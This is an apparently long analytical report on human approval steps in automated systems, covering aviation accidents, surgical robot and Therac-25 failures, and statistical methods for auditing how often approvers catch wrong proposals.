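### China Airlines 140 and an accidental go-around

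A pilot who abandons a landing can press a go lever beside the thrust levers. The automation then adds power and guides the aircraft through a climb, so the pilot approves the whole manoeuvre with one small movement. This helps because a pilot close to the ground has no time to approve each step separately.

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,000 feet he pressed the go lever by mistake. Japanese investigators thought the lever's position contributed to the mistake, because a pilot could trigger it while moving the thrust levers normally.

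The new mode, which had been approved by accident, appeared on the display. The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to disengage it, but the crew did not manage to withdraw the approval.

The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back to the approach path. The crew also engaged the autopilot while the aircraft was still in go-around mode. The autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser to make the aircraft climb, while the first officer used the elevators behind it to push the nose down. The two roughly cancelled out at first, so the aircraft's path gave little sign of how far the stabiliser had moved.

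Pushing hard on the column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, as it would have in most other modes, and the stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When the captain took over and tried to climb, the nose rose to more than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It crashed about 100 seconds after the first officer had pressed the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

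In June 1993, Airbus had recommended that airlines install a modification that disconnects the autopilot when a pilot pushes hard against it in go-around mode above a certain height. China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. After the accident, the French authorities made the modification mandatory.

Moving or guarding the go lever would make accidental presses rarer, but a strong guard could delay a genuine go-around. The modification avoids that delay by leaving the lever easy to press, and it uses what an alarmed pilot is likely to do anyway. An enabling control on a surgical robot works on the same principle.

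### TransAsia 235 and a cross-check that stopped nothing

TransAsia Flight 235, a twin-propeller ATR 72, took off from Taipei's Songshan Airport on 4 February 2015. At about 1,200 feet, a fault in the right propeller's control system turned the blades edge-on to the airflow, so the right engine stopped producing thrust. The aircraft could have kept flying on the left engine.

A warning identified engine two, on the right, as the one that had failed. About five seconds later, the captain who was flying said he would pull back the thrust lever of engine one. The other pilot, also a captain, asked him to wait and cross-check, but he reduced the power of engine one anyway.

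The monitoring pilot then correctly named engine two as the failed engine, but the crew continued shutting down engine one and cut off its fuel 46 seconds after the warning. With neither engine producing thrust, the aircraft lost speed and stalled repeatedly. The flying pilot realised shortly before the crash that he had pulled back the wrong lever, and an attempt to restart the engine came too late. The aircraft hit a road bridge and fell into a river about two minutes after the first warning, and 43 of the 58 people on board died.

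The screen showed the right information, and a second person had read it correctly. But the confirmation did not block any action, because the flying pilot's hand was already on the lever and the aircraft accepted his input. A review of this accident that counted only spoken confirmations might still conclude that the gate had worked.

Pilots shutting down an engine usually pull back its thrust lever first, which is meant to reveal whether they have chosen the wrong engine. In this case the crew had already lost power from one engine and were soon dealing with a stall warning, so the further loss was harder to interpret. Pulling back the lever is reversible, but pilots benefit from that only if they pause afterwards and check what has changed.

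Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found that the TransAsia crew had not followed the procedure for identifying an engine failure, and it criticised the airline's training. The flying pilot had shown difficulty with engine failures after take-off in earlier assessments. Within days of the accident, Taiwan's regulator tested the airline's other ATR pilots on such emergencies, and ten failed. The airline retrained its pilots.

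These changes depended on people following the procedure better. The equipment could also help, because the aircraft already had data on which engine was producing thrust. If a pilot pulled back the lever of the only working engine, the computer could immediately announce "Engine one is working". It should not lock the lever, because the working engine might be on fire or the sensors might be wrong. The alert would support the second pilot's objection and leave the decision with the crew.

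### The wrong switches on a Delta 767

On 30 June 1987, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 with about 200 people on board took off from Los Angeles and climbed over the Pacific. A caution light came on for the electronic engine controls, the computers that regulate the engines. The captain meant to operate the switches for those controls but instead moved the two nearby fuel switches, and both engines stopped.

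The aircraft was at about 1,700 feet. The crew turned the fuel back on, but the aircraft descended to about 600 feet before the engines restarted. Nobody was hurt, and the flight continued to Cincinnati.

The captain made a reasonable decision but reached for the wrong switches. Asking whether he wanted to switch something off would not have caught the error, because he did. A second pilot could have caught it by looking at the captain's hand before he moved the switches, but not by discussing the caution light.

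The two sets of switches also needed very different levels of protection. Switching off an engine's electronic control changes how precisely the engine runs, and the crew can usually switch it back on without losing much. Cutting off fuel to both engines at 1,700 feet leaves the crew little time to restart them. Because the switches were close together, a pilot who meant to switch off the electronic controls could cut off the fuel by mistake.

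The FAA soon ordered airlines to add protection against accidental movement of the fuel switches, and later 767s have the engine control switches on the overhead panel. Moving the engine control switches is especially effective because a pilot reaching overhead can't accidentally move a fuel switch between the seats. A stiffer switch or a hinged cover gives less protection if the neighbouring switch needs the same movement, because a pilot who reaches for the wrong switch will still make that movement.

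### What is known about Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. The 787's fuel switches must be lifted before they can be moved, yet both moved to cutoff in flight.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing* quotes its finding that the switches "transitioned from RUN to CUTOFF position one after another", one second apart. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* puts the cutoff about three seconds after lift-off. The switches returned to RUN 10 to 14 seconds later. The engines had begun to restart when the aircraft hit the ground, about 29 seconds after the cutoff.

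The cockpit recording also captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not. The preliminary report paraphrases this exchange and does not identify the speakers.

None of this establishes why the switches moved. A flight recorder stores only the electrical state of a switch, so it cannot show who moved it, and the reply on the recording fits several explanations. Hindustan Times suggests that the exchange points to an unintentional cutoff, but that is the newspaper's inference. Other press accounts have pointed towards the captain, and pilots' associations in India have objected strongly to those accounts.

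One explanation was that the locking feature had failed. Air India told investigators that it had not done the inspections suggested in the FAA's 2018 warning about disengaged locks, because they were not mandatory. On 29 July 2026, the Indian government told parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). Prokerala's longer version of the story, under the same title, adds that the manufacturer had tested the switch and that the thrust control module was still being examined in Seattle.

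This makes a faulty lock less likely, but it comes from a government summary, and the full test results are not public. It also leaves open whether someone moved the switches deliberately or by mistake, or whether something else caused the change. In June, *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the engine analysis was unfinished. The aviation site aero.de wrote on 3 August that India had still not published a full report (*Indien*, 2026).

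Assigning the accident to any failure mode would therefore be premature. Designers can still learn from the timing, since returning the switches to RUN within 14 seconds was too late.

An interlock could stop anyone from cutting off both engines just after take-off, but it would have to allow pilots to restart engines that had lost thrust. Boeing's procedure for a loss of thrust on both engines is to move both fuel switches to cutoff and then back to RUN. If the interlock wrongly detected that the engines were working, it could block the restart. Until investigators know why the switches moved, nobody can say whether an interlock would have helped.

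### Choosing a response to each kind of failure

An accident can involve more than one failure, and each may need its own remedy. At Cali, for example, a better check of beacon names would not have kept Tulua on the map display.

Investigators can usually identify the relevant remedy by asking what the pilot meant to do. The Delta captain meant to move different switches from the ones he moved, so separating them helped. Separation would not have helped the flying pilot at Taipei, who pulled back the lever he meant to pull. He needed evidence that his decision was wrong while he still had time to act on it.

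The table lists the failures and the sign of each that was, or would have been, visible to the crew. Manufacturers or regulators adopted the responses to hidden side effects, the wrong mode, consent that is hard to withdraw, and the wrong control. The other responses are reasonable inferences from the accidents, but they need testing, partly because each could cause false alarms or delays.

| Failure mode | Visible sign | Design response |
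|---|---|---|
| Approval without a check (the beacon at Cali) | The draft route runs off the map, away from the airport | Use the same names on charts and screens, and flag a large detour before approval |
| Approval with a hidden side effect (Tulua at Cali) | A waypoint disappears from the map | Keep the waypoint on the display |
| Right number in the wrong mode (probable at Strasbourg) | The aircraft descends about four times as fast as it should | Give the two kinds of value different formats |
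| Accidental activation (Nagoya) | "Go around" appears on the mode display and thrust increases | Put the control where normal hand movements will not trigger it |
| Consent that is hard to withdraw (Nagoya) | The pilot and the autopilot push in opposite directions | Disconnect the autopilot when the pilot pushes hard against it |
| Confirmation that does not hold back the action (Taipei) | One pilot names an engine while the other pulls back a different lever | Announce at once that the selected engine is working |
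| Wrong control (Los Angeles) | The pilot's hand is on the fuel switches, and both engines lose power | Move the less critical switches elsewhere and guard the fuel switches |

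## How approval failed in surgical robots

The public record of surgical robot failures is less detailed than that of air crashes, where investigators can often recover what the crew said and what the flight computer held. In the United States it consists mainly of reports to MAUDE, an FDA database in which manufacturers, hospitals and others describe suspected problems with medical devices. A report usually describes the device problem and what happened to the patient, but seldom the plan the surgeon saw or whether anyone compared it with the patient before approving it. The database may therefore contain the same short account of an injury whether the surgeon approved a bad plan or the robot carried out a good one badly.

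### Fourteen years of reports

The largest analysis, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), covers MAUDE reports from 2000 to 2013 on robots used in minimally invasive surgery. It found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats this as the most comprehensive data available.

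The researchers sorted the malfunctions that affected patients or interrupted surgery into five main categories, which overlap.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
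| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

None of these categories is about approval, partly because most of the robots were ones the surgeon steers, like the da Vinci, so there was no plan to approve.

The researchers also read a sample of 86 death reports and 410 injury reports to find the causes. About 7% of each group listed a mistake by the surgeon or staff as the cause. These figures don't measure how much harm comes from careless approval, because 27 of the death reports gave no usable cause, and manufacturers and distributors, who filed about 98% of all the reports in the database search, may not know what the surgeon was looking at.

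The number of reports is an even worse guide to danger. It grew about 32-fold after 2006, while the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. Reports increased as more hospitals used robots and after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, and publicity probably encouraged people to report. Alemzadeh and colleagues add that hospitals and manufacturers miss or leave out some events, so the true rates are probably higher.

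The timing of detection bears on where to put a gate. In 1,019 cases, staff found the malfunction before the operation started, and they had to switch to another technique in only two. In the other 8,363 malfunction reports, they switched 629 times, or 7.5%. A team that finds a fault before the first cut can often replace the part. But early detection may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of reports may have involved different kinds of malfunction.

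### Movement without a command

Some reports describe instruments that moved without a command. During a heart bypass operation in 2008, a robotic arm holding a stabiliser against the beating heart moved for no known reason and damaged the left ventricle. The surgeons opened the chest to repair it. In another bypass, reported in 2010, an instrument seemed to stick when the surgeon moved the hand control, then jumped forward and punctured an artery.

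An approval gate could not have prevented either injury, because the robot never requested approval. In the second case, the surgeon gave a command, but the robot carried it out late and all at once. Releasing an enabling control helps only if the arm responds, so preventing this kind of failure requires better hardware or an independent brake.

It is hard to tell how common such movements are. The category of unintended operation also includes instruments that would not open or that the system did not recognise, and the paper gives the category's share of all reports as 8.6% in one place and 10.1% in another. The category also does not separate movements the machine started from those a surgeon triggered by accident, as the first officer did with the go lever at Nagoya.

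The system errors are closer to a gate, because a person may have to acknowledge a fault before the robot continues. Each robotic joint has two position sensors, and the most frequent error codes in the reports indicate that these sensors disagree by more than the permitted amount. Nine codes for this fault account for 213 mentions in total.

The robot treats a disagreement between two sensors as a recoverable fault, but the surgical team can't tell which sensor is right. Pressing the button confirms only that somebody has seen the message, and the robot's software has to check that the two readings agree again. Surgeons stopped using the robot in 330 of the 536 system errors, which suggests that they did not routinely dismiss these faults. The counts don't show how often a team acknowledged an error and later had the same error again.

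### Bone cut in the wrong place

Orthopaedic robots follow a plan or boundary the surgeon has approved, so their records should be more informative. Zheng and colleagues found 839 FDA reports about orthopaedic robots on the US market, according to *Use of the VELYS Robotic‐Assisted Solution in knee arthroplasty*, a review of research on one knee robot. Of these reports, 159 were about the VELYS, and 49 of those described "inappropriate bone resection", meaning the surgeon or robot removed the wrong bone or the wrong amount.

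The label "inappropriate bone resection" covers wrong cuts caused by a bad plan, a bad registration, a tracker that somebody knocked after registration, or a saw blade that bent. The first three each need a different check, and no approval will help if the blade bends.

The 49 reports were a larger share than for other robots, but the review warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because people did not define or report events consistently.

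Dretakis and Koutserimpas (2024), in *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*, list wrong registration and loose checkpoints among the problems that surgeons can cause. Checkpoints are there to reveal movement, so a loose one will give the surgeon a warning even when the bone and the tracker are where they should be. A surgeon who has traced a few warnings to loose checkpoints may be less careful with the next warning, which could be real. The article is a commentary on the technique, so it does not report how often these problems occur.

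Newer counts have the same limits. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in FDA reports from 2017 to 2021, including 304 hardware failures during surgery. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) found 140 reports to the Australian regulator between July 2012 and December 2025, including 46 for the ROSA robot and 45 for the Mako. Comparing the two robots' rates would require knowing how often surgeons used each one.

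### The ROBODOC trial

Clinical trial data include the total number of operations as well as the failures. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients who needed a new hip to conventional surgery or to the bone-milling robot ROBODOC. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), the surgeons had to switch to operating by hand because of a "failure of the system". With so few operations, the true rate could be from about 11% to 28%.

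That phrase could cover a broken part, a registration the robot rejected or a cut that stopped because the bone had moved, so the conversions are not evidence that surgeons approved bad plans. Some may even have happened because an interlock worked correctly. They do show that a surgeon using this robot had to be ready to finish about one operation in six by hand.

The results for the other 61 patients are more relevant to approval. Their legs were closer to equal in length and their implants were better aligned with the bone than in patients who had conventional surgery. But 11 of the 61 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 conventional surgery patients. Eight of the robotic patients needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, while none of the conventional surgery patients needed one for those reasons. In each of these operations, the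 surgeons found a torn tendon in the gluteus medius, a muscle that helps steady the hip.

Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations. If they were right, the robot carried out accurate plans and still left some patients worse off. A plan drawn on a CT scan shows how the implant will fit the bone, so a surgeon could check every dimension without learning anything about the muscle. Whether the cutter tore the muscle or the surgeons damaged it while making room for the robot, the plan would have looked the same.

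Leaving out the 13 converted patients makes the comparison less reliable, because their hips may have been unusual. But even if none of them had dislocated a hip, the dislocation rate for robotic surgery would have been 11 out of 74, or 15%, compared with about 4% for conventional surgery.

### Sinus surgery and a wrong position on the screen

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head during sinus surgery, which takes place close to the brain and the main arteries. It is not a robot, because the surgeon holds and moves the instruments. But a surgeon who checks the screen before advancing an instrument is using it much as someone approving a robot's actions uses a registration check.

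In 2021 Acclarent announced that the software in its surgical navigation device now used machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in 2026, compared reports to the FDA from before and after the change. The FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during the device's first three years or so on the market, without AI. After AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

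Nobody has confirmed these reports, and several of them may describe the same incident. Reports about surgical robots also multiplied after 2006 without any rise in injuries and deaths per operation, so even a striking increase in reports does not show that the AI made the device more dangerous. Judging that would require knowing how many operations surgeons performed with each version.

Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued in Texas. Both allege that the system misled the surgeon and that a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, was damaged as a result. One suit also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that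 no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both cases were ongoing when it published. According to the suits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

Firmer evidence shows that the position on the screen could be wrong. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that one software version displayed the wrong tip position for certain curettes (scraping instruments). Acclarent warned that this could lead to a leak of fluid from around the brain, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. It told hospitals to stop using those curettes with the system until they installed a corrected version.

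The FDA attributed the fault to a change in the software's design and did not mention AI. Both lawsuits are about operations in which the surgeon widened a sinus with a balloon, so a recall over curettes doesn't prove either patient's case. But it does show that a software update can make a surgeon's check unreliable. Even a surgeon who carefully compared the planned position with the displayed one would have been relying on a display that was wrong.

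### The Therac-25 and the "P" key

The best-documented failure of an approval step in medicine involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine rather than a surgical robot. It treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it is known to have given six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government documents.

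The operator positioned the patient, left the shielded room and typed the treatment details at a console. The computer compared these entries with the settings the operator had made by hand in the room. If they matched, it displayed "verified", and the operator could start the beam with the "B" key. Early users complained that typing took too long, so the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), let them copy the settings by pressing the return key. Entries copied this way would match the settings even if the settings were wrong.

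When the machine detected what it classed as a minor fault, it paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed. It allowed five such restarts before it required a full reset. Some messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers.

Operators saw these messages often. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 pauses on some days because the dose rate was too low. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her training had also taught her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Her experience and training could therefore have led to both habituation and automation bias.

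At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", and the same thing happened. After four of these restarts, the machine required a reset. The patient complained of a burning sensation. She died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement. An AECL technician later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment.

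In an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. Leveson and Turner explain that she made the correction so quickly that one part of the software missed it while another acted on it. The machine moved its equipment into position for electrons but kept the settings for X-rays, which need about 100 times the beam current. The screen showed the corrected treatment and "beam ready", and she approved it, but the machine delivered a different treatment.

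The machine then paused with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, and the operator pressed "P". The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient had felt a shock and was getting up from the table. The second burst hit him as he got up, and he died five months later. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

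Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake with another patient. This time the intercom was working, so she heard a loud noise and ran into the room without pressing "P", but the first burst had been enough to kill him.

Leveson and Turner considered the user interface "really a side issue" in the Therac-25 accidents, and the older Therac-20 supports their view. It contained the same software error, but separate electrical circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses. A similar circuit would have protected all the patients at Tyler, which a more careful operator would not have done.

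The "P" key itself did harm by letting operators repeat a dangerous treatment after the machine had detected that something was wrong. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make the machine stop completely after a dose-rate fault. AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. That would have made no difference at Tyler, where the operator pressed the key only once.

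The regulator's solution was better, but it would have been hard to carry out at first. Investigating 40 pauses a day for ten minutes each would have taken staff more than six and a half hours. AECL would have had to eliminate the harmless pauses, which it should have done anyway.

### Comparison with aircraft

Several of the failures that investigators found in aircraft also appear in the medical record, though the evidence for them is uneven.

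| Failure | In aircraft | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without a check | The beacon at Cali | Well documented: the "P" key on the Therac-25 |
| Harm that the proposal did not show | The deleted waypoints at Cali | Likely: muscle damage in the ROBODOC trial |
| A misleading display | The ambiguous number at Strasbourg | Well documented: the false underdose at Tyler and the curette position in the TruDi recall |
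| Accidental activation | The go lever at Nagoya | Unclear: reports mix it with machine faults |
| A spoken objection that stopped nothing | The engine shutdown at Taipei | Unclear: reports seldom describe what the team said |

Wrong registration is mostly a problem in surgery. Terrain doesn't move, so a pilot can rely on a map that is months old. A CT scan may be just as accurate when the operation begins but no longer match the bone's position a minute later because someone leaned on the patient's leg. In some operations, ROBODOC has paused when the bone moved, and the surgeons registered it again and continued after a short delay.

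A patient under general anaesthetic also can't contradict the display the way the first patient at Tyler did, by pounding on the treatment room door. The injury may not be obvious for some time either. One patient in the TruDi lawsuits had left hospital before it became apparent that she had had a stroke. A radiotherapy patient in Yakima, Washington, developed dead tissue six to eight months after her overdose, and by then her doctors had considered her heating pad as a cause and rejected it. Pilots who approve a wrong route usually find out within minutes, which makes it much easier to connect the approval with the result.

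Data are most lacking for the robots that depend most on approval. Alemzadeh and colleagues' figures end in 2013, before the AquaBeam waterjet robot reached the US market and more than a decade before its successor began to suggest landmarks with AI. Like aircraft accident reports, even complete reports on surgical robots would leave out errors that somebody caught, such as a misplaced landmark that the surgeon moved.

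## Auditing a gate in service

An auditor starts with ordinary commands, most of which went well, rather than with one that went wrong, as an accident investigator does. The auditor then tries to find out how many wrong commands the approvers stopped and how many they let through.

Suppose that in a gate's first year of service, approvers received 10,000 proposals, approved 9,988 and refused 12. An auditor could follow the same steps whether the proposals were route changes or cutting plans.

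### Coverage and the approval rate

The auditor should first count the consequential commands in the machine's own log rather than in the record of approvals, which omits commands that skipped the gate. If 10,000 consequential commands went through the gate and the machine carried out another 500 without a proposal, the coverage is 10,000 out of 10,500, or about 95%.

Even with a good approver, a gate with low coverage can let many wrong commands through. If 80% of commands pass through the gate and the approver catches 75% of the wrong ones, the gate stops only 60% of all wrong commands, assuming that commands outside the gate are wrong just as often.

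The approval rate, 99.9%, is the easiest figure to calculate, but it is nearly useless alone because it would be the same in all three of these cases.

| Case | Wrong proposals | Rightly refused | Wrong but approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very accurate machine and a perfect approver | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| The gate in this audit, as estimated below | About 109 | 9 | About 100 | About 8% |
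| The same machine and an approver who refuses 12 proposals at random | About 109 | Probably 0 | About 109 | About 0% |

### Reviewing approved commands

To tell these cases apart, somebody has to check commands that the approvers accepted. Suppose independent reviewers pick 500 of the 9,988 at random and find that 5 were wrong. That is 1%, so about 100 of all the approved commands were probably wrong. The reviewers also examine the 12 refusals and conclude that 9 were right. The catch rate is then

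9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Finding 5 errors in 500 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2.3%. Between 32 and 232 wrong commands may therefore have passed, which puts the catch rate between about 4% and 22%. Even the top of that range is far below the 75% in the earlier example of a seeded-error test.

This gate may still be worth keeping. With the earlier illustrative values, the nine catches prevented 9,000 units of harm, while about 1,030 units were lost to the reviews and the three false refusals. But the 100 wrong commands that got through did about 100,000 units of harm. The machine is wrong about once per 90 proposals, so the operator would probably gain most by fixing it.

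Finding no errors in a sample does not by itself show that approvers catch most wrong proposals. If the reviewers had found no errors in 500 approved commands, about 60 wrong ones could still have passed, and approvers could have caught as few as 13% of the wrong proposals. To show that approvers caught at least half, the reviewers would need to check about 2,600 approved commands and find no errors.

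Reviewers can use their time better by checking a larger share of the commands they suspect, provided they weight each group's results by its size. Suppose people approved 1,000 of the commands within two seconds. The reviewers check 250 of these and find 20 wrong, then check 250 of the other 8,988 and find 1 wrong. They would estimate 80 wrong commands in the first group and 36 in the second, or 116 in total. Pooling the samples without weighting would give 21 errors in 500 and a false estimate of about 420.

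Reviewers make mistakes too, and if they miss a quarter of the wrong commands, the true catch rate in the main example is closer to 6% than 8%. Reviewers need better evidence than the approver had, such as the recording of the controller's clearance or a scan taken after the operation. They should not know which proposals the approver refused, so the auditor should mix the 12 refusals in with the sample.

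For each wrong command, the reviewers should then ask whether the approver could have spotted the error from the evidence available at the time. If not, asking approvers to be more careful will not help, and the designer needs to add another source of information.

### Refusals, approval times and bypasses

Refusals are usually rare enough for the auditor to examine them all. Corrections also show disagreement with the machine, so the log has to keep the machine's original proposal alongside the version the person approved. Otherwise, a surgeon who moves a landmark by 4 mm and then approves the result will appear to have agreed with the software. The auditor should also check what happened after each refusal, because a refusal achieves little if the machine proposes the same thing again and a colleague approves it.

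The number of mistaken refusals may help explain why the catch rate is so low. In the seeded-error test, approvers caught 75% of wrong proposals and refused 5% of correct ones. If they now approved nine out of ten proposals without reading them and reviewed the rest as they did in the test, they would catch about 8% of wrong proposals, as in this audit, but would also refuse about 50 correct ones. They refused only three, so they may be reading more than the catch rate suggests but be very reluctant to refuse. The auditor should ask them what happens when they refuse a proposal, since a refusal may mean rebuilding the whole plan.

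Approval times can show that a proper review was impossible. If a new route takes ten seconds to read, a pilot who approves it in two has not read it, unless the crew reviewed it earlier. An average can hide this, because a few long pauses offset many instant approvals. A long approval time is poor evidence of a careful review, since the approver may have been talking to somebody. Managers should not make approval time a target, or people will learn to wait before pressing the button.

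The auditor then needs to explain the 500 commands that skipped the gate. Perhaps 400 were automatic speed changes that the designer left off the original list, which is a fault in the design. The other 100 might come from people who switched to a mode without a gate or used a colleague's login. They may have had a good reason, such as an approval screen that loads too slowly, so the auditor should talk to them before recommending a lock.

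### Repeating the seeded-error test

A review of approved commands covers only the errors the machine happened to make that year. Repeating the seeded-error test, which uses known errors, lets the auditor compare the results with those from before the gate entered service. Airline pilots already train regularly in simulators, where an instructor can include a wrong clearance without endangering anyone. Surgeons can take the test on recorded images.

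If approvers catch 75% of the errors in the test but only 8% in service, the cause is probably their working conditions, such as time pressure, the rarity of errors or the trouble that follows a refusal. If they do badly in both, the display or their training is a more likely cause. The operator should also repeat the test after any software update that changes the proposals, even if the approval button stays the same.

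The results should go to someone who can change the design. For instance, if most of the missed errors are deleted altitude limits, the manufacturer can change how the proposal displays them and then measure the catch rate again.

### What airlines can observe

Airlines have four main sources of information about how pilots use a gate, and each leaves something out.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
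|---|---|---|
| Observers on normal flights | Whether the second pilot looked at the draft before the first pressed EXEC | Rare errors, and how crews behave when nobody is watching |
| Flight data monitoring | Where the aircraft went and when it exceeded a limit | What the pilots saw, said or intended |
| Confidential reports | Why a crew approved something wrong | Errors that nobody noticed or chose to report |
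| Cockpit voice recordings | Whether the second pilot spoke before the action | Where either pilot was looking |

In a line operations safety audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights and record problems and how the crew handle them. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas began developing the method in 1994, after analysts found that existing data showed too little about whether crews followed procedures.

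The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) recommends observing at least 50 flights in each fleet and repeating the audit every three years. Fifty flights are enough to show how crews usually check a route change, but not how often they catch a dangerous one. If each flight has five route changes and one in 1,000 changes is dangerous, observers on 50 flights will most likely see no dangerous changes.

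The FAA suggests that if 5% of crews get a callout wrong, the problem may be with those crews, but if half of them do, the problem is probably with the procedure. An auditor who finds that half of all crews skip the second pilot's review should therefore examine the gate before blaming the pilots.

The guide's treatment of chance is less careful. In its example, an airline finds unstable approaches on 16% of flights, changes its procedures and finds 12% three years later, which the FAA counts as a success. But even with 300 flights in each audit, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. The airline would need about 1,200 flights in each audit to be likely to detect a real drop of that size.

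Flight data monitoring can help because it runs continuously, and the FAA recommends it for tracking changes between audits. Computers search aircraft data for events such as an excessive descent rate. If the recorder stores route changes, an airline could also search for routes that a crew executed and replaced within a minute. The crew might have wrongly approved those routes and noticed late.

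Confidential reports are more useful for finding causes than for estimating rates. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined a random sample of 1,299 reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and found that 75, or about 6%, described pilots' memory failures. They sorted these into failures of monitoring, missing cues, habits that took over, and intentions that the pilot had not formed clearly. A designer can use such explanations to decide where a reminder might help. But the 6% covers only what pilots reported, and they cannot report lapses they never notice.

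Voice recordings can show whether a confirmation came before or after the action, as they did for the Taipei engine shutdown, but they are mainly evidence for accident investigators. Many recorders overwrite the sound after two hours, and airlines don't normally listen to recordings from uneventful flights.

### Sixty flights from the spare seat

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) contains the most detailed published evidence on how pilots check each other in normal service. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines on six types of aircraft. He noted every deviation he could see from the airline's written procedures, however minor, and whether anybody corrected it.

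The observer recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring and 314 involved the main tasks of operating the aircraft. The pilots were not especially careless, because a flight has so many steps that the researchers estimated they probably deviated at well below 1% of the opportunities. Some deviations were also sensible responses to an interruption.

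The correction rate is more worrying. Only 161 of the deviations (18%) were corrected, 11 of them by Berman himself. The rate varied widely with the type of deviation.

| Deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot omitted a required verification | 113 | 1 (1%) |
| A pilot made a callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| A pilot answered a checklist item without looking properly | 43 | 7 (16%) |
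| A pilot made an error in using the flight management system | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| A pilot made an error in using the mode control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |

A skipped check usually has no visible effect, unlike a wrong setting on the mode panel, which soon has one. This is a serious weakness in any gate that relies on one pilot waiting for the other, because the other pilot is unlikely to object when the first doesn't wait. On one flight, the captain entered and executed a direct route without waiting for the first officer to confirm it. On another, the first officer paused before executing a change so that the captain could check it, and the crew did the same for every such entry for the rest of the flight.

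A reviewed command can still do more than the pilots want. One crew, climbing through 9,000 feet, received a speed restriction of 270 knots above 10,000 feet. The captain programmed and executed a climb at the correct speed, but the command took effect immediately, and the aircraft accelerated past the 250-knot limit that applies below 10,000 feet.

Rank also seems to matter. Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or were less willing to speak up. An auditor should therefore report separate catch rates for monitoring captains and monitoring first officers.

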